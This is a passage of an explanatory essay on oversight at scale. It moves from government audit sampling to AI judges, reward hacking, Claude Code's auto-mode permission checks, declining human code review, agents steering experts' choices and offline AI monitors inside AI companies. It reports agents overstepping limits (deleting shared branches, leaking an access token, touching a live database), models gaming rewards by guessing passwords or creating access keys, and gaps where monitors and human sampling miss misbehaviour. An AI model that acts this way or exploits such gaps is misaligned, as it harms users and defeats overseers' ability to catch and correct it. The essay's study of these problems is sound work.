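These tests help only if someone collects the results and acts on them. In 2016 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that some American airports had not reported results on officers' ability to identify prohibited items, although the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) required it. The TSA itself had found the pass rates from one of its undercover testing programmes unreliable. It later followed GAO's 2016 recommendation to collect complete results from the false-image tests. A later audit covered by Defense Daily found that inspectors had submitted nine weaknesses from undercover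 tests to a formal process for fixing them since 2015, and that none had been resolved by September 2018.

### Random review at the Board of Veterans' Appeals

The US Board of Veterans' Appeals decides disputes over veterans' benefits, mostly disability payments, and a veteran who loses can appeal to a separate court. Between 2003 and 2016, the Board drew 5% to 10% of its judges' draft decisions at random for review. A team of staff attorneys read these drafts and, when they found a legal error, wrote to the judge proposing a correction. The random sampling gave researchers an unusual chance to measure what such a review achieves.

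The attorneys read a random sample of drafts, so the unread drafts could serve as a comparison group. *Quality Review of Mass Adjudication* (Ho, Handan-Nader and colleagues, 2019) compared the two groups using records of almost 600,000 cases. Review had no appreciable effect on how often veterans appealed or how often the court sent decisions back, although reducing the number sent back was one of the programme's stated goals. One of the researchers, David Ames, had run the Board's review office.

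The Board reported that 91% to 95% of its decisions were accurate. The rate seems to be that high mainly because the Board defined error narrowly. *When the VA misrepresents performance, veterans suffer*, an article from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research, reports that reviewers found defective reasoning one-sixth as often as the court did in the same decisions. *VA Disability Benefits* (Curda, 2023), GAO's testimony to Congress, explains that reviewers looked only for errors the Board considered "undebatable", and that most of the team and its chief had to agree on an error before a judge heard about it. The judge could then ignore the advice, and the Board did not track whether judges corrected the errors.

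Ho and colleagues conclude that the review was probably ineffective by design, because correcting more errors would have conflicted with meeting the Board's accuracy target. Another explanation is that the reviewers objected to so few drafts. In fiscal year 2022, they found errors in 144 of 1,779 drafts appealed under the newer rules, or 8.1%. If they objected about as rarely during the study years, even correcting every error they found would have prevented few of the court's objections, unless the reviewers and the court were finding the same errors. This explanation also suggests that the standard was too lenient.

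The sampling was mostly sound. The 2022 sample gives an error rate of 8.1% with a margin of about 1.3 points, and Curda estimates from it that between 1,620 and 2,220 of that year's 23,529 decisions under the newer rules may have contained errors. But this margin accounts only for chance in which decisions were sampled, not for the errors that the Board told its reviewers to disregard.

The definition of an error alone can change the measured accuracy by several points. GAO's *Veterans' Benefits* (2002) criticised the Board for understating its accuracy by counting mistakes in format, such as grammar and spelling. Leaving them out raised the figure for 2001 from 87% to 92%. The change was reasonable, since a spelling mistake rarely costs a veteran money, but a later reader who compared the two figures might have thought the Board had improved.

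The court sent back about three-quarters of the appealed decisions that reviewers had passed, but veterans appealed only about 10% of the Board's decisions in 1999 and 2000. If that share still held, the court sent back about 7% of all the decisions reviewers had passed. Accuracy by the court's standard would then have been at most about 87%, compared with the reviewers' 94%. It may have been much lower, since nobody knows how the court would have ruled on the decisions that weren't appealed.

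Board officials told GAO that the court's most common complaint, inadequate explanation, is subjective, and that the two sides often agree to send a case back without a judge examining it. A badly explained decision can still be right. But court officials said that these agreements generally involve an acknowledged mistake or a need for more information, so they shouldn't be dismissed as technicalities.

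The accuracy rate also gave no warning of a problem. The Board decided 52,661 cases in 2017 and 85,288 in 2018, a rise of 62%, and still reported an accuracy rate of 94%. One judge told the researchers about having to sign decisions that he or she would never have signed in earlier years. *Due Process and Mass Adjudication*, a companion article that also covers two other agencies, describes deep ambiguity about the purpose of the agencies' quality checks.

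The Board could have tested its reviewers with old drafts that the court had either sent back or upheld, without telling them which were which. Since 2024, judges have had to state in writing whether they accept a reviewer's correction, according to the updated page for GAO's *VA Disability Benefits* (2023). The page still listed all four GAO recommendations as open.

### Inside and outside the sample

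If the readers are competent and error is defined honestly, an organisation can use a random sample to measure its error rate and notice when the rate changes. A small sample reveals only large changes. If the rate rises from 1% to 2%, the average number of errors in 300 cases rises from three to six, and six errors can easily turn up by chance at the old rate. With its far larger samples, Pinterest can usually detect a week-to-week change of 5% to 6.5% in the level of violations.

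A sample also supplies more representative training data than flagged cases do, as it does for card payments, and keeps people practised at judging whole cases. It can deter deliberate abuse too. Someone who makes 100 false claims in a system that checks 1% at random has a 63% chance that a reader will see at least one. The deterrent works only if the reader recognises the claim as false and something happens as a result. At the Board, judges could disregard the reviewers.

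Sampling benefits people outside the sample only indirectly. If an organisation reads 300 of ten million cases a day, each case has about a one in 33,000 chance of being read. Finding an error in the sample can still help others if the error has a common cause, as the false Robodebt debts did, and the organisation looks for everyone affected. An error rate also doesn't explain the reasons for a decision. A veteran whose claim the Board has refused needs to know which evidence it rejected and why, even if 99% of its refusals are correct.

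Sampling offers almost no protection against rare disasters. If one catastrophic error occurs among ten million cases each day, a reviewer who reads 300 random cases a day will find one about every 91 years, and more than 33,000 will happen in that time. When a single error could kill someone, an organisation needs a safeguard on every case that could cause it, even if its samples have shown no errors.

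## AI models grading AI outputs

AI companies create most of the cases they have to judge. To train a language model, a company has it answer a huge number of prompts and reinforces the better answers. Suppose one training run produces ten million answers. At two minutes each, people would need about 333,000 hours to rate them, at a cost of $8.3 million if they earn $25 an hour. A large AI company could afford that, but the delay is a bigger problem. The model changes as it learns, and each batch of answers needs scores before the next can begin.

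Testing requires many more judgements. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 describes about 4,100 simulated sessions that tested the model for bad behaviour. An AI judge scored each session on several dozen dimensions, producing more than 100,000 scores for one model.

### From human choices to AI choices

The original method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, has three steps:

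1. The language model writes two answers to the same prompt, and a person picks the better one.
2. The company uses many such choices to train a reward model, a second model that gives any answer a score.
3. The language model practises on new prompts, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely.

A common formula for turning two scores into a prediction of people's choice is

chance that people prefer A to B = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(score of B − score of A)).

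If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the predicted chance that a person prefers A is 73%. Training adjusts the reward model until its predictions fit the choices people made. So even in this method, people judge only a sample of answers, and the reward model grades all the practice answers in step 3.

AI feedback replaces the person in step 1. For *Constitutional AI* (2022), researchers at Anthropic wrote a short list of principles. The model used them to criticise and rewrite its own answers to harmful requests, and the researchers trained it on the rewritten versions. An AI model then compared pairs of answers and chose the one that better fitted a principle. People still compared answers for helpfulness, but not for harmlessness. Crowd workers judged the assistants trained on AI feedback less harmful than equally helpful ones trained on human feedback.

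The researchers wanted AI to help supervise other AI, and they wanted to change the model's objectives without collecting new human labels each time. They also wanted fewer evasive answers and more transparent rules. Transparency is an advantage because an outsider can read a list of principles far more easily than tens of thousands of choices by raters.

*RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2023) compared human and AI feedback on summaries, helpful dialogue and harmless dialogue, and found them about equally effective. AI feedback improved a model even when the AI labeller was an exact copy of that model before training. Taking scores directly from an existing language model worked better than training a reward model. But ordinary people can judge a summary or a polite refusal fairly well, so these results are weak evidence about work that people find hard to assess.

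A company can check some answers without a judge, by running the code or using a proof checker. For the rest, *JudgmentBench* (2026) describes rubrics (lists of criteria for grading an answer) and comparisons between answers as the two dominant forms of feedback.

### The case for AI judges

AI judges are cheap and fast. They can also apply the same instructions to the first answer and the ten-millionth, while human raters get tired and disagree with each other. This consistency helps only if the judge is right, because a consistent judge also repeats its mistakes.

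A stronger argument is that people can no longer assess some outputs well. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes CriticGPT, a model that OpenAI trained to point out problems in AI-written code. On code with naturally occurring errors, evaluators preferred its critiques to human ones 63% of the time. It also caught more bugs than contractors OpenAI paid to review code, and it found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data rated "flawless".

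CriticGPT also reported bugs that did not exist, which could lead reviewers into mistakes they would otherwise have avoided. Contractors working with the critic caught about as many bugs as the critic did alone, and reported fewer nonexistent ones. The experiment is therefore evidence against unaided human review, but it doesn't support removing the human. It also has nothing to do with volume, because a reviewer who can't find the bug in a program would still miss it if that were the only program they had to read.

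### What developers disclose

Anthropic still pays crowd workers for "preference selection, safety evaluation, and adversarial testing", according to its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5, from June, and its September system card. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra says the company improved grading during reinforcement learning, but doesn't explain who or what does the grading. An outsider can't tell from these documents what share of the judgements people make.

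*Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) describes a model trained to write grading criteria for research reports. The training relied mainly on people's preferences, supplemented by an AI judge's scores.

Anthropic reports that people wrote most of the roughly 2,100 scenarios used in its 4,100 test sessions. Claude Mythos 5, the previous model, conducted many of the sessions and judged every session. The whole assessment produced tens of thousands of transcripts, and experts read hundreds of them. Anthropic chose those transcripts "by a variety of means", so this sample can't establish the judge's overall error rate.

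In June, Anthropic also had an AI grader look for signs that a version of the model was deliberately underperforming on tests of dangerous abilities. A researcher read the nine transcripts that scored above a low threshold. Reviewing only flagged cases cannot reveal what the grader missed.

### Helping people judge harder work

CriticGPT is an early example of scalable oversight, the attempt to supervise AI systems whose work is too difficult for people to judge without help. In another method, debate, two AI models argue for opposite answers and a person decides between them. Debate is meant to make flaws easier for the person to spot, since each model can point out flaws in the other's argument.

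*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested this in experiments with 507 people. Participants chose between a true and a false statement about an unfamiliar scientific or technological development. They then read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, each defending one of the statements, and chose again. About half started with a mistaken belief about the general topic.

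Debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, a statistically significant improvement. When a single AI adviser argued for one of the two answers, accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%. The debate result is encouraging, but based on the percentages, only 92 people appear to have judged the debates. The final 57.6% therefore has a margin of error of about ten points either way, so guessing, which would achieve 50%, falls within the range. Groups of people using weighted voting did better, rising from 45.8% to 65.3%.

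The results for AI judges were mixed. In one set-up, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though that drop was not statistically significant. So a company that replaces human reviewers with a weaker AI model can't assume that a method that helps people will also help the model.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) is more optimistic about AI judges, but it also cites experiments with four games in which every method of oversight worked less well as the supervised system became stronger. In all such experiments, researchers must already know the right answers to score the judges, so they can only imitate a situation in which nobody knows them.

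### Judges with the same blind spots

A second reader is most useful when it makes different mistakes from the first. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how far AI models meet this condition. They started from an existing formula:

similarity = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance).

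Here two models agree on a question if both are right or both are wrong. Two unrelated models that are each right 90% of the time would both be right on 81% of questions and both wrong on 1%, so they would agree on 82% by chance. If they agree on 94%, that is 12 percentage points above chance out of a possible 18, so their similarity is 12 ÷ 18, or about 0.67. Goel and colleagues' version also accounts for which wrong answer each model gives and how confident it is.

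The researchers then had nine AI judges mark 39 models' written answers to 8,707 questions as right or wrong, without an answer key. Judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them, with an average correlation of 0.84. Those higher marks were partly deserved, because accurate models tend to resemble accurate judges. After the researchers controlled for accuracy, the correlation was still between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge. One judge from the Qwen family marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct, compared with 67% for a larger Llama model. On a multiple-choice version with known answers, the Qwen model scored 41% and the Llama model 51%.

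Goel and colleagues found that, across 130 models, the more capable ones made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers. They did not establish why, and they measured similarity on multiple-choice questions, which are unlike most of the work AI models do. More recently, *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) also found that models from different companies make similar mistakes. On one test, leading models from different companies had an error correlation of 0.42, about the same as different versions of Google's Gemini had with each other.

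This makes a panel of judges less valuable than it looks. If k judges have an average error correlation of r, they are worth about

k ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r)

independent judges. Six leading models with a correlation of 0.44 are worth 1.9. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven developers on questions about whether one sentence follows from another, taking the majority view of 100 people as the right answer. The panel was right 72.0% of the time and its best member 71.8%. Independent judges of the same quality would have reached about 94% by majority vote.

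All nine models gave the same answer to 319 of Kohli's 1,000 questions, and about 29 of those answers were wrong. As in Yorke's test, people who read only the cases where the models disagreed would never see these errors.

The people had also disagreed about many of these questions, so some of the models' "errors" may be reasonable minority views. This is a serious objection to all such studies, because when several models disagree with a human label, the label may be wrong. CriticGPT, for example, found errors in data that people had rated "flawless". But a company can't settle such a disagreement by asking another model with the same training. It needs an expert to check the answer, or a test that doesn't depend on anyone's opinion.

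Mixing different kinds of judge may help. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, the errors of leading models had a correlation of only 0.07 with those of open-weight models, which anyone can download, although the leading models were more accurate. But mixing isn't guaranteed to work. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with another type of AI judge and found that both made errors on many of the same cases.

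Anthropic tests for a cruder bias by showing its models the same bad transcript twice, once with Claude named as the author and once with another company's model. Mythos 5 showed no significant favouritism, while Mythos 5.1 was about 0.1 points more lenient to Claude on a ten-point scale. The difference is reassuringly small, but the test measures only the effect of the name. It can't show whether a judge overlooks a kind of mistake, because the judge would overlook it under either name.

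### Training against the judge's mistakes

A mistake that hardly matters in testing can become serious in training. Suppose one in 1,000 answers is a bad one that the judge gives a perfect score, and no good answer ever gets one. A random sample of the judge's grades would look excellent. But if the company keeps only the highest-scoring of every 1,000 answers, it will keep a bad one about 63% of the time. Reinforcement learning has a similar effect, which researchers call reward hacking, because it makes the kinds of answers the judge overrates more common.

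Anthropic found an example while training Mythos 5.1 to use a computer. Some tasks opened with a login screen but did not supply a password. The scoring rewarded the model for guessing common passwords, such as "admin123", and in extreme cases for creating new access keys. This flaw was in the training tasks and may not have involved an AI judge, but the mechanism is the same. In a separate test on tasks without the flaw, every Claude model Anthropic tested searched for credentials every time.

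People discovered the problem by reading transcripts. Anthropic then audited all its computer-use tasks, found that about half rewarded cheating or made it possible, and removed those from future training runs until it could improve them. Earlier checks had missed the problem partly because Anthropic had run them with weaker models, which couldn't find some of the tricks. It also hadn't rechecked old tasks after improving its procedures. A check on a judge or task can therefore go out of date even if the judge or task stays the same.

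On a large group of coding tasks, Mythos 5.1 earned a reward by cheating in about 0.06% of attempts, a lower rate than any earlier model Anthropic compared it with. This is good news if the figure is right, but it comes from another AI model, Claude Opus 4.8, acting as judge.

Models may also learn to think about the grader. At the start of this stage of training, Mythos 5.1 mentioned a grader in most of its long coding sessions, although the instructions had not referred to one. In training tasks about honesty and harm, it did so in around 5% of sessions at the end of the stage. Anthropic doesn't think most of these sessions involved cheating. But a model that works out what a grader rewards may behave differently when it thinks it isn't being graded.

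Debate might make a judge harder to fool. Carro and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Kenton and colleagues in which training with debate led to less reward hacking than ordinary AI feedback. They also cite work by Wells and colleagues in which the debaters learned to exploit the judge too.

### How many human labels are enough

People still have to decide what counts as good. *Can Programs Replace LLM Judges?* (2026) tested AI-written programs that grade how relevant a document is to a search topic. The written guidelines didn't specify where the human assessors drew the line between grades, and the programs graded too generously. Giving them 16 human labels per topic raised agreement with the assessors by 0.096 to 0.166, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. More than half the gain came from the first four labels, one for each grade.

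Human labels also show where an AI judge is reliable. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (Kim, 2026) cites a study of empathic communication in which agreement between experts and AI ranged from 0.17 to 0.86 across 21 aspects, where 0 is no better than chance. An average would hide the aspects on which the judge agrees with experts little more than chance would predict. AI judges also tend to favour long answers and answers in a certain position, biases that some human raters share. *DIAL* (2026) corrects the position bias by combining many AI comparisons with a small number of human ones.

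Kim calculates how many human ratings a test needs when an AI judge rates everything. The saving again depends on R², which measures how well the judge's ratings predict the human ones. Suppose a test would need 200 human ratings without AI, and R² is 0.7. With 2,000 AI ratings, 65 human ratings give the same precision. More AI ratings hardly help after that, because the number of human ratings can't fall below 200 × (1 − 0.7) = 60. If R² were 0.1, the minimum would be 180.

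A company testing its newest model may not be able to save that much. Kohli cites a proof by Dorner and colleagues that no statistical correction can cut the number of human labels by more than half if the judge is no more capable than the model it grades. In Kim's example, the company would need at least 100 human ratings instead of 65. The developer of the most capable model would welcome help the most, but it faces this limit because it has no better model to use as a judge.

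*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* recommends at least 30 randomly chosen human labels for each condition in a test and advises against using a judge at all if R² is below 0.2.

The company needs fresh labels whenever it changes the model, the judge or the judge's instructions, because a judge can be much less reliable on one model's answers than on another's, as Fiedler found. For Anthropic's audit, 30 labels on each of 40 dimensions would take 1,200 expert readings per model. At half an hour each and $150 an hour, they would cost $90,000, about a hundredth of what it would cost to have people rate the ten million training answers. For rare kinds of misbehaviour, the experts would need to read more of the risky sessions and weight the results accordingly, as Pinterest does with posts.

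## People approving AI agents' actions and code

An AI agent can delete a database before anyone has looked at its work, unlike an AI judge, which grades work that already exists. Developers who use a coding agent such as Anthropic's Claude Code let it edit files and run commands on their own computers. Until August 2026, Claude Code by default asked the user to approve each edit or command before carrying it out.

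Anthropic had good reason to ask users to approve agents' actions. Its *How we built Claude Code auto mode* lists mistakes from an internal incident log. Agents had deleted shared branches of code after misreading an instruction, uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster, and tried to make changes to a live database. In each case the agent was trying to help and went further than the user intended.

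### A prompt for every command

Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* explains that the tool's original settings required approval for every file change and every shell command (a typed instruction to the computer), so nobody could start a long task and walk away. Developers had to make dozens or hundreds of these decisions a day. At ten seconds each, 200 prompts would take 33 minutes, which a company could accept. The interruptions probably waste more time, because the agent waits until the user answers. Much of the volume came from the tool's design, which required approval for harmless edits as well as deletions.

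According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), 62% of users had at some point switched off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks off. Users approved 97% of the prompts that did appear. Anthropic blames approval fatigue, in which people who see too many requests stop paying attention to what they approve.

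If 97% of the commands were fine, a perfectly attentive user would approve 97% of them, so the 97% approval rate doesn't prove that users approve out of habit. A seeded test can distinguish attention from habit, and Anthropic ran one before it changed the default.

### How auto mode decides

Since 14 August 2026, new Claude Code sessions on most individual and team plans have started in auto mode, in which software approves or blocks the agent's actions. It works in four steps:

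1. Actions that can't change anything, such as reading a file, go ahead. So do actions that the user has allowed with a narrow rule.
2. Edits inside the project folder also go ahead, because the user can inspect and undo them later.
3. For everything else, including most shell commands, an AI model gives a quick yes or no. Its instructions tell it to err towards blocking.
4. If the quick answer is to block, the model considers the action again, this time reasoning step by step, and makes the final decision.

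When auto mode blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to do the task. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the user has to approve actions again.

The first two steps sort actions by whether they can do lasting harm, which reduces the volume without AI judgement. Anthropic ran an early test of the other two steps on 10,000 ordinary actions from its employees' sessions and 52 real cases in which an agent had overreached.

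| | Harmless actions blocked | Overreaching actions missed |
|---|---|---|
| Quick answer only | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Quick answer, then reconsideration | 0.4% | 17% |

Reconsidering kept about 810 of the 10,000 ordinary actions from being blocked, but it also let through more of the dangerous ones. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the model had recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" has not necessarily agreed to the agent overwriting the project's shared history.

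The model that checks the actions is a version of Claude, so it could share the agent's blind spots, as AI judges often do. Anthropic shows it the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, so that the agent can't persuade it to approve an action.

### One dangerous command per session

For the seeded test, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. The testers worked on coding tasks in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the experimenters replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Approving it did nothing, because only the text had changed. The experimenters then gave the same commands to auto mode.

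The testers blocked 143 of the commands, or 13.6%, and auto mode blocked 937, or 89%. Anthropic also reports that auto mode blocked 800 commands that the testers approved, while the testers blocked six that auto mode allowed. The rest of the table follows from these figures:

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
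| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Requiring both the testers and auto mode to approve every command would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%, only about half a percentage point more than auto mode alone. The testers caught 5% of the commands that auto mode missed, compared with 13.6% of all commands, so commands that got past auto mode tended to get past people too.

Testers also did worse as sessions went on, blocking about 17% of the dangerous commands early on and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode's rate stayed the same. Boredom is the obvious explanation, though the testers who reached 50 prompts may also have been the ones who clicked fastest.

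### Careful review and habitual clicking

This is some of the strongest evidence for taking people out of individual review, because it compares people and software on the same cases with known answers. But Anthropic sells the product, designed the test and chose the commands. The testers also had nothing of their own to lose, and a developer whose own database is at risk might read more carefully. However, the testers knew they were being evaluated, which should have made them more careful too.

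The software looks worse on the 52 real cases. It missed 17% of them, or about nine, with a margin of error of roughly ten points either way. Some of the 52 were in the test because an employee had refused to approve the action, so people working on their own projects do sometimes stop an agent that overreaches. The true miss rate could be higher, because the set can't include overreach that nobody noticed.

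Anthropic acknowledges that the experiment compares auto mode with approving actions out of habit. Its engineers write that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who checks every action carefully, and "not a drop-in replacement for careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure". When Anthropic made auto mode the default, it still advised users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

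Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety software had flagged. Of the sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. This is weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work, and because an AI model graded the harm.

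The experiment had no group of people who saw only the riskier actions. If users were prompted only for actions the quick filter blocked, which would include 8.5% of harmless ones, someone who now sees 200 prompts a day would see about 17. Anthropic's data gives some reason to think they would read these more carefully. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents for whole tasks. People seem to pay more attention when decisions are fewer and larger, but plans may also have more wrong with them. A user can reject a plan because it is clumsy, whereas most individual commands are routine.

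Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, has had a similar mode called Auto-review since April 2026. Outside testers working with Anthropic have tried to get harmful actions past both companies' checks, and each check let some through.

### Twice as many code changes

Approving a command can take a second, but reviewing code takes longer because the reviewer has to understand it. Developers usually submit their work as pull requests, which are sets of proposed changes that a colleague reads before they become part of the product. AI has also multiplied the number of pull requests to review.

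*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) is a study of a software company whose chief technology officer set a goal in June 2025 of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The researchers analysed 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026. Monthly output per active developer rose from 21.2 pull requests in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. The researchers estimate that AI increased output by a factor of about 1.5 to 2.1.

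The company's total volume rose 3.1-fold, while the number of reviewers grew by only half. The last column of the table below combines the rise in volume with the change in each share, so it is approximate.

| Pull requests with | Share before | Share by the end | Change in number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% | 2.4 times |
| A written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% | 1.7 times |
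| No human review | 11% | 32% | 9 times |
| AI review | 19% | 84% | 14 times |

People reviewed more pull requests than before, but about nine times as many as before went through without any human review. The median reviewer commented on about three a month throughout, while approvals without comment roughly doubled. The median pull request also grew from 35 lines to 61, so the amount to read grew faster than the number of pull requests.

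A reviewer may read a change carefully and approve it without comment because it needs none. The reviewers could also open the code, whereas Cigna's doctors signed denials in batches without the patients' files. But the company's code review records don't show which approvals were careful.

Public records suggest that the change is widespread. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined pull requests from 224 organisations, mostly AI developers. About 80% of pull requests without detectable AI use received a formal human review. The rate for those with detectable AI use was typically about eight percentage points lower. By June 2026, human comments per thousand lines had fallen to 36% of their early-2024 level for AI-assisted changes and 46% for the rest, some of which may contain AI-written code that left no trace. Better code would also attract fewer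 comments, so the fall doesn't by itself prove that reviewers are less careful.

### Changes that nobody undoes

At the company He and colleagues studied, code quality did not visibly suffer. The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change fell slightly. In the two weeks after merging AI-written code, developers were also no more likely to submit a bug fix than a new feature. This is good evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, and it is consistent with hurried human reviews never having caught much.

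A revert, however, happens only when someone notices a fault, traces it to a particular change and decides to undo the change instead of repairing it. A count of reverts therefore leaves out undiscovered security holes and code that works today but that no one will understand next year. Some faults may also take longer to find when fewer people read the code.

The share of changes that are bad can also fall while their number rises, as in Naito's example of the review agency. He and his colleagues estimate that reverts per developer rose 1.4-fold while all pull requests rose 1.8-fold. Bug fixes rose 2.6-fold. They can't tell whether developers were clearing old bugs or fixing new ones made by AI, because they have no records of what each fix repaired.

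The company could find out more by having senior engineers read 200 randomly chosen changes that no person had reviewed and 200 that someone had. At half an hour each, this would take 200 hours. The engineers would need to allow for differences between the two groups, since developers may send riskier changes to a person.

### Anthropic's own bottleneck

Anthropic has the same problem with its own code. Its *When AI builds itself* calls human code review "a new bottleneck" and reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026. In the second quarter of that year, the typical engineer merged eight times as many lines a day as in 2024, though Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

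An automated Claude reviewer now reads every proposed change. Anthropic tested it on past code and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on the claude.ai website. Engineers had missed all of those bugs, so this is a real benefit. But the test didn't include bugs the engineers had caught, so it can't show how many of those Claude would have missed. The experiment with permission prompts measured misses in both directions, and a fair test of code review would need to do the same.

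Calling review a bottleneck makes it sound like a fault in the process. A company that produces code faster than its staff can understand it could produce less, or keep human review for the code where mistakes would do the most damage. Anthropic and its competitors have a commercial reason to avoid producing less. Anthropic relies on other safeguards too, including AI monitors that watch agents across the company.

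### Choosing what the agent prefers

If software checks routine actions and reads the code, people can concentrate on decisions that need judgement. According to Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026), the usual assumption is that experts still make the decisions that matter. In *Who’s Aligned to Whom?*, Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin tested this assumption with 50 people experienced in working out cause and effect from data.

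Each participant used Claude Code to analyse data from a fictional farming cooperative and recommend whether to extend an advisory service to all its farms or end it. They made four analytical decisions, each with two reasonable options. *AI advice and expert judgment* (Turner, 2026) describes one of them, whether to measure success by crop yield per hectare or per dollar spent. For each decision, a coin flip secretly set which option the agent would favour, and the agent then made the best honest case for it.

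Participants chose the agent's option 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if the agent had no influence. Those who had already taken a side were 53 percentage points more likely to switch when the agent disagreed with them than when it agreed.

The agent's preference about the final recommendation had a smaller effect, 17 points, which was not statistically significant. But its preferences on the four earlier decisions alone predicted 82% of the recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common one. The agent may therefore have influenced the conclusion mainly through those earlier decisions, which a manager who reads only the recommendation would not see.

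More than half of the participants rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. When they explained their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, but only 15% mentioned the agent. So an organisation can't find out how much its experts defer to an agent just by asking them.

Both options were reasonable, so following the agent was not a mistake in the way that approving a dangerous command was. An expert with no strong preference might sensibly accept a good argument. The agent also helped the participants. According to IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study, 55% of analyses done without AI had serious flaws in their methods or code, compared with 6% of those done with it, and the median time fell from 90 minutes to 65 with AI.

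The harm comes when a company treats the expert's approval as an independent check. If 20 teams use the same model and it favours the same option each time, their agreement may reflect the model's bias rather than 20 separate judgements. IT之家 reports that the researchers warn of this false consensus, including in reviews of AI safety.

Volume can't explain the result, since each participant had more than an hour to make only a handful of decisions. Having fewer approvals may therefore help people notice a dangerous command without making their judgement independent of the agent's. The researchers suggest that agents present the best case for both sides or ask for the user's view first. Recording that view before the agent gives its own would at least let an organisation count how often its experts change their minds, and in which direction.

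## AI monitors watching agents inside AI companies

In August 2026 about 30,000 AI agents were doing research and engineering at Anthropic at any one time, according to company figures that Pistillo and colleagues quote. In OpenAI's research organisation, agents do 5.7 days of work for every day a person works. Much of this work goes into building and testing the next models, so both companies worry about misaligned agents, which pursue goals their developers did not intend. Such an agent could sabotage a safety test or tamper with its successor's training.

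Checks like auto mode decide whether an agent may take an action. The companies also have AI monitors look for misbehaviour afterwards by reading transcripts, the full records of what agents saw, wrote and did. *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, from the AI policy research centre GovAI, calls this offline monitoring because it doesn't intercept the actions. GovAI knows of only two companies that have published information about their offline monitoring, OpenAI and Anthropic.

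### From transcript to reader

OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists four automated layers. The first consists of activation probes, small detectors that look for warning signs in a model's internal activity. The next three are an AI reviewer, an investigative agent and an automated investigation, and people respond at the end.

Anthropic has two AI monitors that read internal traffic and flag suspicious transcripts. Other software filters out apparent false positives and summarises the rest. Researchers who specialise in controlling AI read about 50 transcripts a week.

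| Anthropic's most-used internal platform | Transcripts per week |
|---|---|
| All transcripts (inferred) | 50–100 million |
| Flagged by AI monitors | about 100,000 |
| Read by people | about 50 |

Anthropic doesn't publish the total number of transcripts. Pistillo and colleagues at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, infer it from the company's statement that its monitors flag one or two transcripts in a thousand. By that estimate, people read between one in a million and one in two million transcripts. If the flag rate counts only transcripts that a monitor checked, the total is higher and people read a smaller share.

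Pistillo and colleagues infer from figures OpenAI published in March that between 0.001% and 0.01% of the company's internal coding transcripts, or 10 to 100 in a million, were sent to people for review. That is a larger share than at Anthropic, but the two companies count different things over different periods.

### What fifty transcripts can show

Suppose one transcript in a million contains a serious fault. At 100 million transcripts a week, about 100 would contain one. If Anthropic's 50 transcripts were a random sample, the chance that they included such a fault would be about 0.005%.

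The 50 real cases come from flags that passed a filter, so they provide little evidence about what the monitors missed or what the filter wrongly removed.

The filter would be fairly easy to check by reading a random sample of the flags it discards. At half an hour each, reading 300 would take 150 hours. If none of them were serious, there could still be about 1,000 serious flags among those discarded each week. Reading 3,000 and finding none would lower that upper limit to about 100 a week.

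Neither GovAI nor Pistillo and colleagues mention people reading a random sample of unflagged transcripts. OpenAI lists "audits of current internal traffic" as one way it evaluates the monitors. Such audits would help if people read some of the transcripts the monitors had not flagged. If another AI model reads them instead, it may miss the same problems the monitors missed.

### The companies' case

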